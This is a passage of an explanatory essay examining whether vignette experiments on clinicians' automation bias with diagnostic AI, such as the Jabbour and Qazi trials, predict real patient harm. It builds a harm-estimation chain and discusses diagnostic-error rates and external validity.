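# Do vignette experiments predict clinical harm from diagnostic AI?

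## What do vignette experiments on diagnostic AI show?

Diagnostic AI is software that suggests diagnoses to a clinician or criticises those the clinician has already made. Doctors were trying out programs such as Quick Medical Reference and Iliad in the 1990s. Newer tools include image classifiers, which can estimate how likely pneumonia is from a chest X-ray. They also include large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on text and answer in prose. All of these tools make mistakes, which the clinician is supposed to catch.

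Much of the evidence on whether clinicians catch a diagnostic AI's errors comes from vignette experiments, in which clinicians diagnose written or on-screen cases. The experimenters show an AI's suggestion with each case, deliberately make some suggestions wrong, and count how often clinicians accept the wrong ones. Many clinicians do accept them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most of the randomised evidence on LLMs comes from static text vignettes or structured tasks. In practice, clinicians see patients in person, are short of time, get information piece by piece, and have someone's health at stake, and the software errs much less often than in the experiments. It is still unclear how well the experiments predict injury to real patients.

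Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output in place of one's own checking and judgement. The idea comes from aviation psychology. In her doctoral thesis, which contains the long form of a 2012 review of the subject, Kate Goddard describes a laboratory flight simulation that Skitka and colleagues ran with students in 1999. Students with unreliable computer advice made more errors than students with none, and they often followed the computer even after a warning that it was fallible. They made errors of commission (following bad advice) and errors of omission (doing nothing because the machine gave no prompt). Experiments on diagnosis deal mostly with errors of commission.

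A seeded error is a wrong suggestion that the experimenters insert on purpose. A wrong switch occurs when a clinician changes a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one after seeing a wrong suggestion, and the switching rate is the share of wrong suggestions that lead to a wrong switch. If a doctor already has the wrong diagnosis in mind and then reads a wrong suggestion that agrees, the case does not count as a switch, because the software did not cause the error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, credits Goddard's review with this way of measuring automation bias and argues that it excludes other errors of thinking.

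### Nine patients who could not breathe

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023), published in JAMA, is a good example of a vignette experiment. It tested clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the 457 participants were hospitalist physicians (doctors who look after inpatients), nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Their median age was 34. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of them did not know that patient demographics can systematically bias an AI model.

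Each clinician received a web survey between April 2022 and January 2023 and worked through its nine vignettes. The vignettes were based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, and included their symptoms, physical examinations, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinician judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause of each patient's condition, and recommended treatment based on that judgment.

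The comparison uses eight of the nine vignettes. Two had no AI input and served as a baseline. The other six included a model's rating of the three diagnoses. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately trained to be biased, for example one that rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Such errors are plausible. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior authors, pointed out that if women are underdiagnosed with heart failure in a dataset, a model trained on it can learn that being female lowers the risk.

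The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's rating with an explanation and 231 to see the rating alone. The explanation was a heatmap over the X-ray marking the areas on which the model had based its rating. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers scored both groups by dividing the number of correct diagnoses by the total number of assessments.

Without AI, the clinicians scored 73%. They scored 75.9% with the standard model, 77.4% when it included heatmaps, and 61.7% with the biased model. MDedge reported that most of the drop with the biased model was in specificity, which means that clinicians accepted diagnoses the patient did not have.

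In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make the logic of such models transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Jabbour's team tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians when a model was biased. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted parts of the image with no bearing on the illness, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought this would be easy to spot. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps scored 63.9%, compared with 61.7% without them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to communicate.

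The 11.3-point drop is a net change in accuracy between one set of cases and another. Nobody in this experiment answered the same case before and after seeing the AI's rating, so individual switches from right to wrong answers can't be counted. Taken at face value, the drop means that about 15% of the assessments clinicians would have got right (11.3 out of 73) went wrong, after subtracting any that the biased models put right.

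### The same test with ChatGPT

An LLM's paragraphs of fluent argument are plausibly harder to resist than an image classifier's rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint by Qazi and colleagues later published in NEJM AI, reports a randomised trial of LLM advice. The 44 participants were physicians registered in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically, so any protection that training gives against automation bias should have been visible in this trial.

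The physicians had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources, or both. The 22 physicians in the control arm got unmodified, error-free recommendations, while the 22 in the treatment arm got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, the vignettes were fictitious, and about 70% of participants in each arm chose to consult ChatGPT.

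Three physicians who did not know which arm each answer came from graded the answers against a rubric covering the differential diagnosis (the list of candidate diseases), the evidence for and against each candidate, and the next diagnostic steps. The control arm averaged 84.9% and the treatment arm 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the control arm scored 90.5% and the treatment arm 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

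These averages probably understate the effect of a faulty recommendation, because half the cases in the treatment arm contained no error. If the two arms did equally well on the three cases without errors, the raw gap of 14.4 points on the top diagnosis came entirely from the other three cases, where the gap would be about 29 points.

The gap does not measure the effect of introducing AI, because the control arm also had AI advice, all of it correct. Qazi and colleagues measured how much errors in the advice lowered diagnostic accuracy among physicians who all had AI. If these physicians would have named the right diagnosis 65% of the time unaided, even the ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors helped them, but if they would have managed 85%, it hurt them (both numbers are invented). The trial cannot distinguish these cases because it had no unaided arm.

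In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave one group of physicians an LLM plus conventional resources and another group conventional resources alone. The 50 physicians had 60 minutes for up to six vignettes. Median scores were 76% with the LLM and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the LLM working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. Physicians in that trial therefore gained little from good advice, whereas Qazi's physicians did much worse when given bad advice. The two findings are compatible, but subtracting one effect from the other would be a mistake because the doctors, cases and training all differed.

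The choice of comparison also explains why some published figures look alarming. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design of a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The first 10 suggested ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops include both the harm from a wrong suggestion and the loss of help from a correct one.

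### Switching before LLMs

Clinicians were changing right answers to wrong ones after consulting computers long before ChatGPT. Goddard screened 13,821 papers from medicine, aviation and other fields, and kept 74. Only two of them tested general diagnostic programs. Four studies recorded people's answers before and after they consulted a computer, which makes it possible to see when someone abandoned a right answer for a wrong one.

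In a 1999 experiment by Friedman and colleagues on Quick Medical Reference and Iliad, the program led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases. In 6% they dropped a correct diagnosis in favour of the program's erroneous advice, leaving a net gain of 6 percentage points. Berner and colleagues (2003) found 21 changes from right to wrong in 272 cases, or 8%. In Westbrook's 2005 study, correct answers rose from 29% to 50% with the system, although in 7% of cases a correct answer became wrong. McKibbon's 2006 study found the highest rate of changes from right to wrong, 11%, but its clinicians answered simulated clinical questions using electronic information sources of their own choosing, which differ considerably from diagnostic AI.

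The historical range is 6% to 11%, but people who quote it tend to forget that it is a share of all cases, including those where the program was right and those where the clinician was wrong from the start. A switching rate is a share of wrong suggestions only, so it would be higher, by an amount that depends on how often the old programs were wrong.

Goddard also pooled four experiments that compared people who received wrong computer advice with people who received none, which is closer to the quantity of interest. In three, participants read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), and in the fourth, nurses checked medication orders. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In the raw totals, 231 of 427 decisions (54%) were wrong with wrong advice, compared with 172 of 407 (42%) with no advice. Wrong advice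 therefore added about 12 wrong decisions per 100 to the 42 that would have been wrong anyway.

Those 12 points are close to the 11.3 that Jabbour's team found with different clinicians, a different task and a much newer technology. Some of that similarity is surely luck, but Goddard judged automation bias to be a fairly robust effect across fields, and the later experiments don't contradict her. In some of the studies she reviewed, researchers looked for automation bias in computer-aided detection, where software marks suspicious spots on an image, and did not find it. One explanation was that the software's false alarms were easy to dismiss because they fell in places where human readers saw nothing.

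### A real effect, on whom?

An experiment has internal validity if the effect occurred in its participants and was caused by what the experimenters changed. Vignette experiments have good internal validity because the experimenters know the right answer to every case and which suggestions they made wrong. Neither Qazi's main result nor Jabbour's appears to be due to chance, but the evidence for Jabbour's is slightly weaker. Qazi's team used random assignment for its main result. Jabbour's experiment randomised the heatmaps, and its loss of 11.3 points comes from comparing clinicians' scores on different cases.

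External validity is a separate property, the extent to which a result holds for other people, cases, settings, versions of the tool and outcomes. There is some doubt about all five here. Jabbour's participants were younger than the average clinician, and Qazi's had taken a particular course. Acute respiratory failure is one of hundreds of problems that bring people to hospital. Answering a web survey is different from working on a ward, and GPT-4o is one model from 2024. Both teams scored answers that had no effect on any patient's health.

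*Augmentation or erosion?* says the mammogram study's design has "strong internal validity" but its figures "cannot be generalized directly to practice". One reason is that the study used no AI. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a newly developed product, so the experiment measured their response to purported AI advice, not to a working tool. Another reason is that a high share of the suggestions were wrong.

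A vignette can look realistic without having external validity. Jabbour's cases look more lifelike than Qazi's because they came from real patients and included the X-rays. That may help, but it does not establish that a clinician who accepts a bad rating in a survey would accept it on a ward. A test can also predict well despite looking artificial. For example, licensing authorities use eye charts to decide who can read a road sign, although the charts look nothing like anything on a road. However detailed a vignette is, researchers still need to compare responses to it with behaviour in the clinic to find out whether one predicts the other.

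Vignette experiments are artificial for a practical reason. Goddard considered a study in working primary care and concluded that it would give reliable results but would not let her manipulate the factors she wanted to study. She argued that researchers need a simulated system that gives wrong advice more often than a real one would, so that they can observe enough errors with a realistic number of participants.

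### How the results become warnings

JAMA published Jabbour's results with an editorial by Khera, Simon and Ross (2023), *Automation Bias and Assistive AI: Risk of Harm From AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support*. They argue that deferring to a model may benefit patients when it performs well, but that when it is inaccurate, "patients may be harmed as clinicians defer to the AI model" (quoted in AuntMinnieEurope). They also predict that the usual time pressure on clinicians will make such errors worse, which is a reasonable guess, but the survey did not test it. The step from a wrong answer to a harmed patient is also an inference, so the "may" in the quoted sentence is appropriate.

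Qazi and colleagues are less guarded. Their trial involved 44 physicians and six invented patients, but their abstract concludes that deference to flawed AI output "highlights critical patient safety risk" and calls for robust safeguards before widespread clinical deployment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, presents the risk to patients as its premise in the first sentence of the abstract. The claim also appears outside medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial of physicians with an LLM as a clear demonstration of what could go wrong in psychological practice, although the cases, the tools and the meaning of a diagnosis are different there.

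The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of the evidence on AI risks published in February 2026, is more careful than either. It lists medical diagnostics among the areas with evidence of automation bias, and says that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. It discusses the bias as a threat to human autonomy and does not estimate injuries. It also reports that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of working with it, which is evidence of fading skill, not of clinicians following wrong suggestions. The same chapter names a lack of access to data on real-world use as a major gap. Elsewhere the report warns that tests before deployment often fail to predict how AI systems behave in the world. That warning is about software, but it is relevant here because a vignette experiment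 tests the software and the clinician together before deployment.

Jabbour's team drew a narrower conclusion than many who cite their study. They wrote that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI, and that careful testing of how AI fits into clinical workflows is essential. The limitations they listed include a young sample and the use of a web survey, which differs from a clinical setting.

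## What links a changed answer in an experiment to harm in a patient?

A clinician who enters the wrong diagnosis in a web survey has hurt nobody. Before the same mistake injures a patient on a ward, several other things have to go wrong as well, and each has its own probability. Multiplied together, they give the number of patients harmed because a clinician followed a wrong suggestion:

harms per 1,000 patients = 1,000 × u × e × d × s × (1 − c) × h

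- u is the chance that the clinician reads the suggestion.
- e is the AI error rate, the chance that the suggestion is wrong.
- d is the chance that the clinician would otherwise have made the right diagnosis.
- s is the switching rate.
- c is the chance that somebody catches the error before the patient leaves care.
- h is the chance that an uncaught error injures the patient.

A vignette experiment estimates s. It usually fixes u and e by design. In Jabbour's survey, for example, the model's rating was on the page, and the researchers decided how many ratings would be wrong. Qazi's trial only partly fixed u, because consulting ChatGPT was optional, so its result mixes u and s. If some cases come without AI, a vignette experiment also gives a rough value for d. It can't estimate c or h, because there is no second doctor and no patient.

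Each term is conditional on the ones before it. For example, d is the clinicians' accuracy on the cases where the software is wrong, which may be much lower than their overall accuracy. The switching rate covers only the disagreements in which the clinician was right and the software wrong. This makes it narrower than reliance, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines as the probability that a person goes with the AI when it disagrees with their own answer. The paper distinguishes between accuracy lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall and accuracy lost by following it in the wrong cases. A clinician can therefore defer to the software as often as an ideal decision-maker would and still have a high switching rate.

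### A worked example

Suppose an experiment has u = 1, e = 0.5, d = 0.8 and s = 0.25. For 1,000 patients, the AI gives 500 wrong suggestions. The clinician would have been right without the AI in 400 of those cases, and switches to the wrong suggestion in 100 of those 400.

Suppose the same clinicians work in a clinic where they read 70% of the suggestions and 8% of suggestions are wrong. For every 1,000 patients, they would read 700 suggestions, 56 of them wrong. They would have been right without the AI in about 45 of those 56 cases, and would switch to the wrong answer in about 11. The clinicians are just as suggestible as in the experiment, but they make about a ninth as many wrong switches. If colleagues catch half of the errors (c = 0.5) and a fifth of the uncaught ones cause injury (h = 0.2), 10 patients per 1,000 would be injured under the experiment's conditions and about 1 per 1,000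 in the clinic.

Doubling any term in the product doubles the estimated harm, so the terms with the widest plausible ranges matter most. Lowering u from 1 to 0.7 reduces the estimate by a factor of 1.4. The switching rate, s, has a twofold range. It might be anywhere from about 15%, the net loss in Jabbour's experiment, to about a third, which is roughly what Qazi's result implies if one ignores that it includes the loss of correct advice. In this example, the difference in AI error rate between the experiment and the clinic changes the estimate sixfold. Catching errors can matter even more, especially when c is already high, since raising it from 90% to 95% halves the harm. Published figures for serious harm per diagnostic error also differ about sixfold. The switching rate, which vignette experiments were built to measure, is therefore one of the smaller sources of uncertainty about harm,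 although it may itself change when wrong suggestions become rare.

Multiplying averages from different studies can also give the wrong result because the terms are not independent. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients are easy to diagnose and 200 are hard. The software is wrong in 2% of the easy cases and 32% of the hard ones, and unaided clinicians are right in 90% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones. The software's average error rate is still 8% and the clinicians' average accuracy is still 80%, as in the clinic above. But the clinicians would have misdiagnosed half of the patients the software gets wrong, so d is 0.5, not 0.8, and the number of wrong switches falls from 11 to 7.

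Selective reading can have the opposite effect. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten dental specialists who had tested an AI tool for diagnosing mouth lesions. The specialists expected to use such tools mainly for complex or ambiguous cases. If the 300 suggestions that clinicians skip are all for easy patients, u is still 0.7, but the clinicians read every error on hard patients, and the number of wrong switches goes back up to about 9. Similarly, s and c may be linked, since an argument that misleads the first doctor may also mislead the senior doctor who reads it in the notes.

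The chain includes only the harm from wrong suggestions, but the net effect on patients also depends on the errors that correct suggestions prevent. If clinicians are wrong in 20% of cases and a correct suggestion corrects them a quarter of the time, the clinic in the first example gains about 32 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients and loses 11. Under the experiment's conditions, the same clinicians would gain 25 and lose 100. A tool can therefore reduce the number of correct diagnoses in an experiment but increase it in a clinic, even if clinicians behave the same way in both. Calculating the net effect on health would also require values of c and h for the prevented errors, which could differ from those for the added errors.

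### Who catches a wrong diagnosis?

A hospital can correct a diagnosis when a senior doctor reviews the case, when test results come back, when the patient doesn't improve on the treatment, or when the patient returns after going home.

*Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 patients admitted from a Swiss hospital's emergency department to its medical wards. Although residents had discussed every case with a senior physician before admission, the emergency diagnosis differed from the ward's final diagnosis in 52 patients (10.1%). Half of these diagnoses were wrong, and the other half were missed or delayed.

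So senior doctors missed a fair number of errors on review, and the ward then found them. According to Ackfeld's team, ward staff are in a better position because they have days instead of hours and can phone the family doctor, get the results of slow tests, discuss the case across specialties and see whether the patient improves. Discrepancies were less common when a specialist had been involved in the emergency department (odds ratio 0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.72), but the study was observational, and emergency doctors may call specialists for a different kind of patient.

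These figures don't give a value of c, because they count only the errors that somebody noticed. If the emergency doctors and the ward settled on the same wrong diagnosis, the case counts as agreement. Ackfeld's team acknowledges that a discharge diagnosis is not a validated standard of correctness.

Patients sent home from the emergency department have no ward team to reconsider their diagnosis, so an error is often caught at a second visit. In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) used the insurance claims of Americans aged 65 and over to study 302,837 hospital admissions for ten dangerous conditions, including stroke, heart attack and spinal abscess. In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous nine days. Some of those earlier visits would have been unrelated to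 the later illness, so Lin's team subtracted the rate of emergency visits among comparable people on random dates. That left 3.2%, ranging from 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding within the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess.

These are also errors that were discovered. A study of hospital admissions leaves out a patient who went home with a missed heart attack and died there. Autopsies are one of the few ways to find errors that nobody caught in time, but few patients who die have one.

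An error can also harm a patient before doctors catch it. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with fever and a red, swollen leg whom doctors treated for erysipelas, a skin infection. When the patient got worse overnight, they suspected a blood clot in the lung. By the next morning they had recognised necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue, and the patient went to emergency surgery. Although the hospital caught the error within about a day, the reviewers classed the harm as moderate.

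In the chain as written, a caught error does no harm. A better version replaces (1 − c) × h with (1 − c) × h + c × k, where k is the chance that an error injures the patient despite being caught. With c = 0.5, h = 0.2 and k = 0.1 (again invented), the clinic's 11 wrong switches injure 1.7 patients instead of 1.1. As c rises, a larger share of the remaining harm comes from the delay before errors are caught.

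### How often does a wrong diagnosis injure someone?

The best-known figures come from *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). It drew on 279 studies and estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 7.1%). It put the share of visits in which a diagnostic error causes preventable harm at 2.0% (1.0% to 3.6%), and the share in which it causes permanent disability or death at 0.3% (plausible range 0.1% to 0.7%). Dividing these two rates by the error rate implies that about 35% of diagnostic errors cause some harm and about 5% cause permanent disability or death.

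The review caused a public dispute, mostly over how it used those percentages. It applied them to all 130 million US emergency visits a year and estimated 7.4 million errors and some 250,000 deaths. But the overall rates relied on three studies from Canada, Spain and Switzerland, with a total of 1,758 patients. According to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), ten emergency medicine organisations signed a letter objecting to "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous conclusions". One of the review's own technical experts had called the national extrapolation a "fatal flaw" before publication. Hardeep Singh, who has studied diagnostic error since 2005, complained of cherry-picking.

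The estimate of deaths was the weakest. It came from a single death in a small study, and its confidence interval ran from 0.005% to 1.1% of visits, or 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The reviewers called that interval implausibly wide and published a narrower range, 0.1% to 0.4%. They chose this range by judgement rather than calculating it as a confidence interval, though it was consistent with estimates from the European studies, which fell between 0.2% and 0.3%. Mark Graber, another specialist in diagnostic error and a peer reviewer of the report, thought that its methods had been reported honestly and that few good studies existed. In their reply to the critics, Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) agreed that the literature was imperfect and that other studies should confirm the results.

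The chain depends on the ratios rather than the national totals, but the ratios are also uncertain. The error rate comes from the Spanish and Swiss hospitals, and the harm rate comes from the Canadian ones. The Canadian study enrolled patients from the high-acuity areas of the emergency department, which probably overstates harm per error. It also left out harm from treatments given for a wrong diagnosis, which understates it. I would treat 35% and 5% as rough orders of magnitude.

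Marx and colleagues avoided this mismatch by counting errors and harms in the same patients. Two internists reviewed the records of 347 people admitted to five Swiss hospitals in 2022 and, with help from senior colleagues, found diagnostic errors in 52 of them (15%). Forty-three of the 52 came to some harm. The harm was minor (inconvenience or dissatisfaction) in 8, moderate (such as a longer stay or an invasive procedure) in 30, and major (death, permanent disability or a life-threatening event) in 5. In half of the patients with an error, doctors had given too much weight to a competing diagnosis, a mistake that a wrong suggestion also encourages. But errors are hard to judge from records. The two reviewers disagreed about 48 patients before discussion, almost as many as the 52 finally judged to have had an error.

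Children seem to fare better. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* reports harm in over half of the missed or delayed diagnoses it identified. Most of the 41 harmed children needed a hospital stay, and one had permanent harm.

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) report a much higher figure for serious harm in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. They pooled five clinical studies with 1,216 diagnostic errors, 374 of which (31%) led to death or permanent disability. Their national estimate has nearly the same ratio, with 795,000 serious harms from 2.59 million missed diagnoses a year. The figure is so far above 5% mainly because it covers only dangerous diseases that doctors missed or diagnosed late. The rate also varies a great deal by disease. In their figures, about half of missed pneumonias end in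 serious harm, compared with about one in eight missed cases of vascular disease outside the five vascular conditions that cause the most harm. These differences rest partly on malpractice claims, so they are less certain than the average.

The last column of this table applies each rate to the 11 wrong switches per 1,000 patients in the illustrative clinic.

| Source | Errors counted | Share causing any harm | Share causing serious harm | Serious harms per 1,000 patients |
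|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2022 | All diagnostic errors in emergency departments | 35% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Marx and colleagues | Errors in medical inpatients | 83% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2023 | Missed or delayed diagnoses of dangerous diseases | Not estimated | 31% | 3.4 |

Even the lowest of these would be a lot of harm by medical standards. The 2023 estimate of serious harm from all diagnostic error is about 0.8 per 1,000 US healthcare visits, so an extra 0.6 would raise it by about three-quarters, before subtracting the harm that correct suggestions prevent.

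None of the three rates fits the vignette experiments well. The 31% rate excludes harm from diagnosing a disease the patient does not have, the main kind of error that biased models caused in Jabbour's experiment. A clinician who wrongly adds pneumonia to heart failure may give unnecessary antibiotics but still treat the heart failure, which is a different risk from sending a stroke patient home.

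Directly comparing the death rates of misdiagnosed and correctly diagnosed patients can misstate the harm, because the two groups may have differed in how ill they were to begin with. In the Swiss study behind the AHRQ review, 8.6% of patients with a wrong emergency diagnosis died in hospital, compared with 3.8% of the others. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 15.7% against 14.9% within 30 days. Among patients with spontaneous bleeding within the brain, those whom an emergency department had first sent home were less likely to die (31.5% against 37.5%). The misdiagnosis surely didn't protect them; small bleeds are less deadly, and they are also easier to miss because they cause milder symptoms. Lin's team adjusted for age and chronic illness but not for how ill patients looked on arrival, which insurance claims don't record.

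### Counting the same rescue twice

The published harm rates, including the 35%, already cover errors that somebody caught. Many of the errors in these studies are known only because a later doctor made the right diagnosis, and the harm rate is an average over all of them, caught or not. It therefore replaces the whole of (1 − c) × h, including the extra term for delay, so 11 wrong switches would harm 11 × 0.35, or about 4 patients. Assuming that colleagues catch half of the switches and multiplying only the rest by 35% would give about 2, which is too low because it allows for caught errors twice.

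A separate value of c is appropriate only if h was estimated from errors that nobody caught, and there is hardly any such evidence. Similarly, if a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion but changes back before giving a final answer, that case is already excluded from s, so it shouldn't count towards c as well.

Using a published rate also assumes that an error caused by software is as harmful as an ordinary one, but it could be more or less harmful. Ordinary diagnostic errors cluster in patients with mild or atypical symptoms. A wrong switch, by definition, happens to a patient whom the clinician would have diagnosed correctly, so the disease may be more obvious. That makes it easier for the next doctor to recognise, but the disease may also be more advanced, which would make a delay more harmful. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

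### Carrying a result from the survey to the ward

The chain shows which quantities are missing. A second problem is whether the one that experiments do measure, the effect of wrong advice on an answer, would be the same elsewhere. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, give a formal account of this, written for political science but general enough to apply here. An experiment estimates

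average over P of [Y(T = 1, c) − Y(T = 0, c)]

where P is the group of participants, T the treatment, Y the outcome and c the context (in this formula, c has nothing to do with catching errors). What a hospital wants to know is the same difference with every element replaced by its own: its own population P\*, treatment T\*, outcome Y\* and context c\*. External validity is the question of whether the two differences agree. It has no answer until somebody specifies the target, and a result can be valid for one hospital and not for another.

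Researchers can apply an experiment's result to other people if whatever decides who takes part is unrelated to the size of the effect, after adjusting for the characteristics they measured. Suppose that junior doctors switch their answers 40% of the time and senior doctors 15%, and that 80% of an experiment's participants are junior. The experiment's switching rate is 35%. In a hospital where 40% of the doctors are junior, reweighting the two groups gives 25%. (These numbers are invented, but experience did make a difference in the mammogram study.) Instead of reweighting, researchers can fit a model that predicts the effect from doctors' characteristics and apply it to the hospital's staff, or they can combine the two methods to guard against a mistake in either. All of these approaches fail if something unmeasured affects both participation and switching. Enthusiasm for AI is an obvious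 candidate, since enthusiasts may be more likely both to volunteer and to follow the software. Researchers need to make the same adjustment for patients, because a set of vignettes may contain a far higher share of hard cases than a clinic does.

Egami and Hartman treat a variable as part of the context, rather than a characteristic of the people, if it was the same for everybody in the experiment. Everyone in Qazi's trial had the same time limit, so the trial has no data on doctors in more of a hurry, and reweighting cannot supply any. If the researchers had randomly given some physicians half the time, they could have adjusted for time pressure. The format of the session is also part of the context. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a rapid, uninterrupted series of cases may itself encourage people to rely too much on AI, and their own participants said that they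 do not normally work that way. To apply a result to a new context, researchers have to assume that they have measured every feature of the setting that changes the effect, and randomisation within the study cannot guarantee that.

The treatment in these experiments is an error seeded in one version of one tool. The result applies to a hospital only if that error has the same average effect as the errors the hospital's own software makes, at their natural frequency and in its own interface. A seeded error might be easier to spot than a natural one because it is cruder, or harder to spot because the researchers chose it for its plausibility. Egami and Hartman argue that the assumption of equal effects is very hard to justify once an experiment is over, and advise researchers to make the treatment resemble its real-world counterpart from the start. For diagnostic AI, that could mean collecting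 real mistakes from a deployed system and showing them to clinicians.

They give the same advice about outcomes, where vignette experiments are furthest from their target. The formal condition is that the treatment has the same average effect on the measured outcome as on the outcome of interest. This condition fails, because an 11-point fall in diagnostic accuracy does not mean that 11 more patients in 100 are injured. The chain gets around this by converting one outcome into the other with values for c and h taken from elsewhere, but it assumes that those values apply to errors caused by AI.

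Egami and Hartman also distinguish generalising the size of an effect from generalising its sign, which requires weaker assumptions. Researchers can test whether the sign generalises by deliberately varying the people, treatments, outcomes and contexts and checking whether it stays the same. Vignette studies have done something like this informally. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in experiments with ECGs, medication orders, chest X-rays and LLM text, and it is reasonable to expect the same direction in a new group of clinicians. But all of those experiments measured decisions on test cases, so they did not test whether the direction also holds for harm to patients. A hospital choosing whether to install a tool also needs the size of both effects to weigh the harm from wrong suggestions against the benefit of correct ones.

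## Do clinicians treat patients the way they answer vignettes?

Most of the studies that compare vignette answers with clinicians' behaviour involved no AI. Researchers ran them mainly because health systems wanted a cheap way to rate the quality of care. They matter for diagnostic AI because vignette experiments measure the effect of AI advice by comparing clinicians' performance with and without it. If clinicians treat real patients differently from written ones, the baseline in those experiments doesn't reflect how they perform in practice.

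Researchers usually compare vignette answers with how clinicians treat standardised patients, who are actors trained to present the same case to every clinician. When the actor books an ordinary appointment and the clinician doesn't know which patient is the actor, the visit shows what the clinician normally does.

### Evidence that the answers match

The best-known favourable evidence comes from John Peabody, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and his collaborators. Their first study, *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), took place in clinics at two US veterans' hospitals. Unannounced actors presented eight cases to 20 physicians, who also answered vignettes that exactly matched the actors' scripts. The researchers scored the actors' reports, the vignette answers and the medical records of the visits against the same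 checklist of recommended steps. The physicians completed 76.2% of the steps according to the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% according to the records.

*Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (Peabody, Luck and colleagues, 2004) repeated the comparison with 116 physicians at four sites, who scored 73% with actors, 68% on vignettes and 63% on records. According to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), the patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, diabetes, vascular disease or depression, and the physicians worked through each vignette on a computer in the order of a normal visit. Vignette scores were closer than record scores to the scores with actors at every site, for every case and at every level of training, and the pattern was similar for preventive care such as vaccination. In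 *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation*, 71 physicians scored 57% with actors, 54% on vignettes and 46% on records.

In both papers, Peabody's team concludes that vignettes are valid, meaning that a group's average vignette score is close to its average score with actors, and closer than its average score from medical records. Records are a weak comparison, because Peabody told UCSF that they probably don't represent a visit well, and his team had found in a related study that they were wrong about the doctor's diagnosis 43% of the time. The checklist covers history-taking, examination, tests and treatment as well as diagnosis, so two groups can get the same total even if one gets many more diagnoses right. Peabody's team did not determine whether patients of lower-scoring doctors had worse health.

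*Methods to improve quality performance at scale in lower- and middle-income countries* (Fritsche and Peabody, 2018) lists Peabody's affiliation as QURE Health Care. The company owns a set of vignettes for measuring clinical care, according to *Randomized prospective trial to detect and distinguish between medication nonadherence, drug-drug interactions*. This commercial interest makes confirmation by other groups more valuable.

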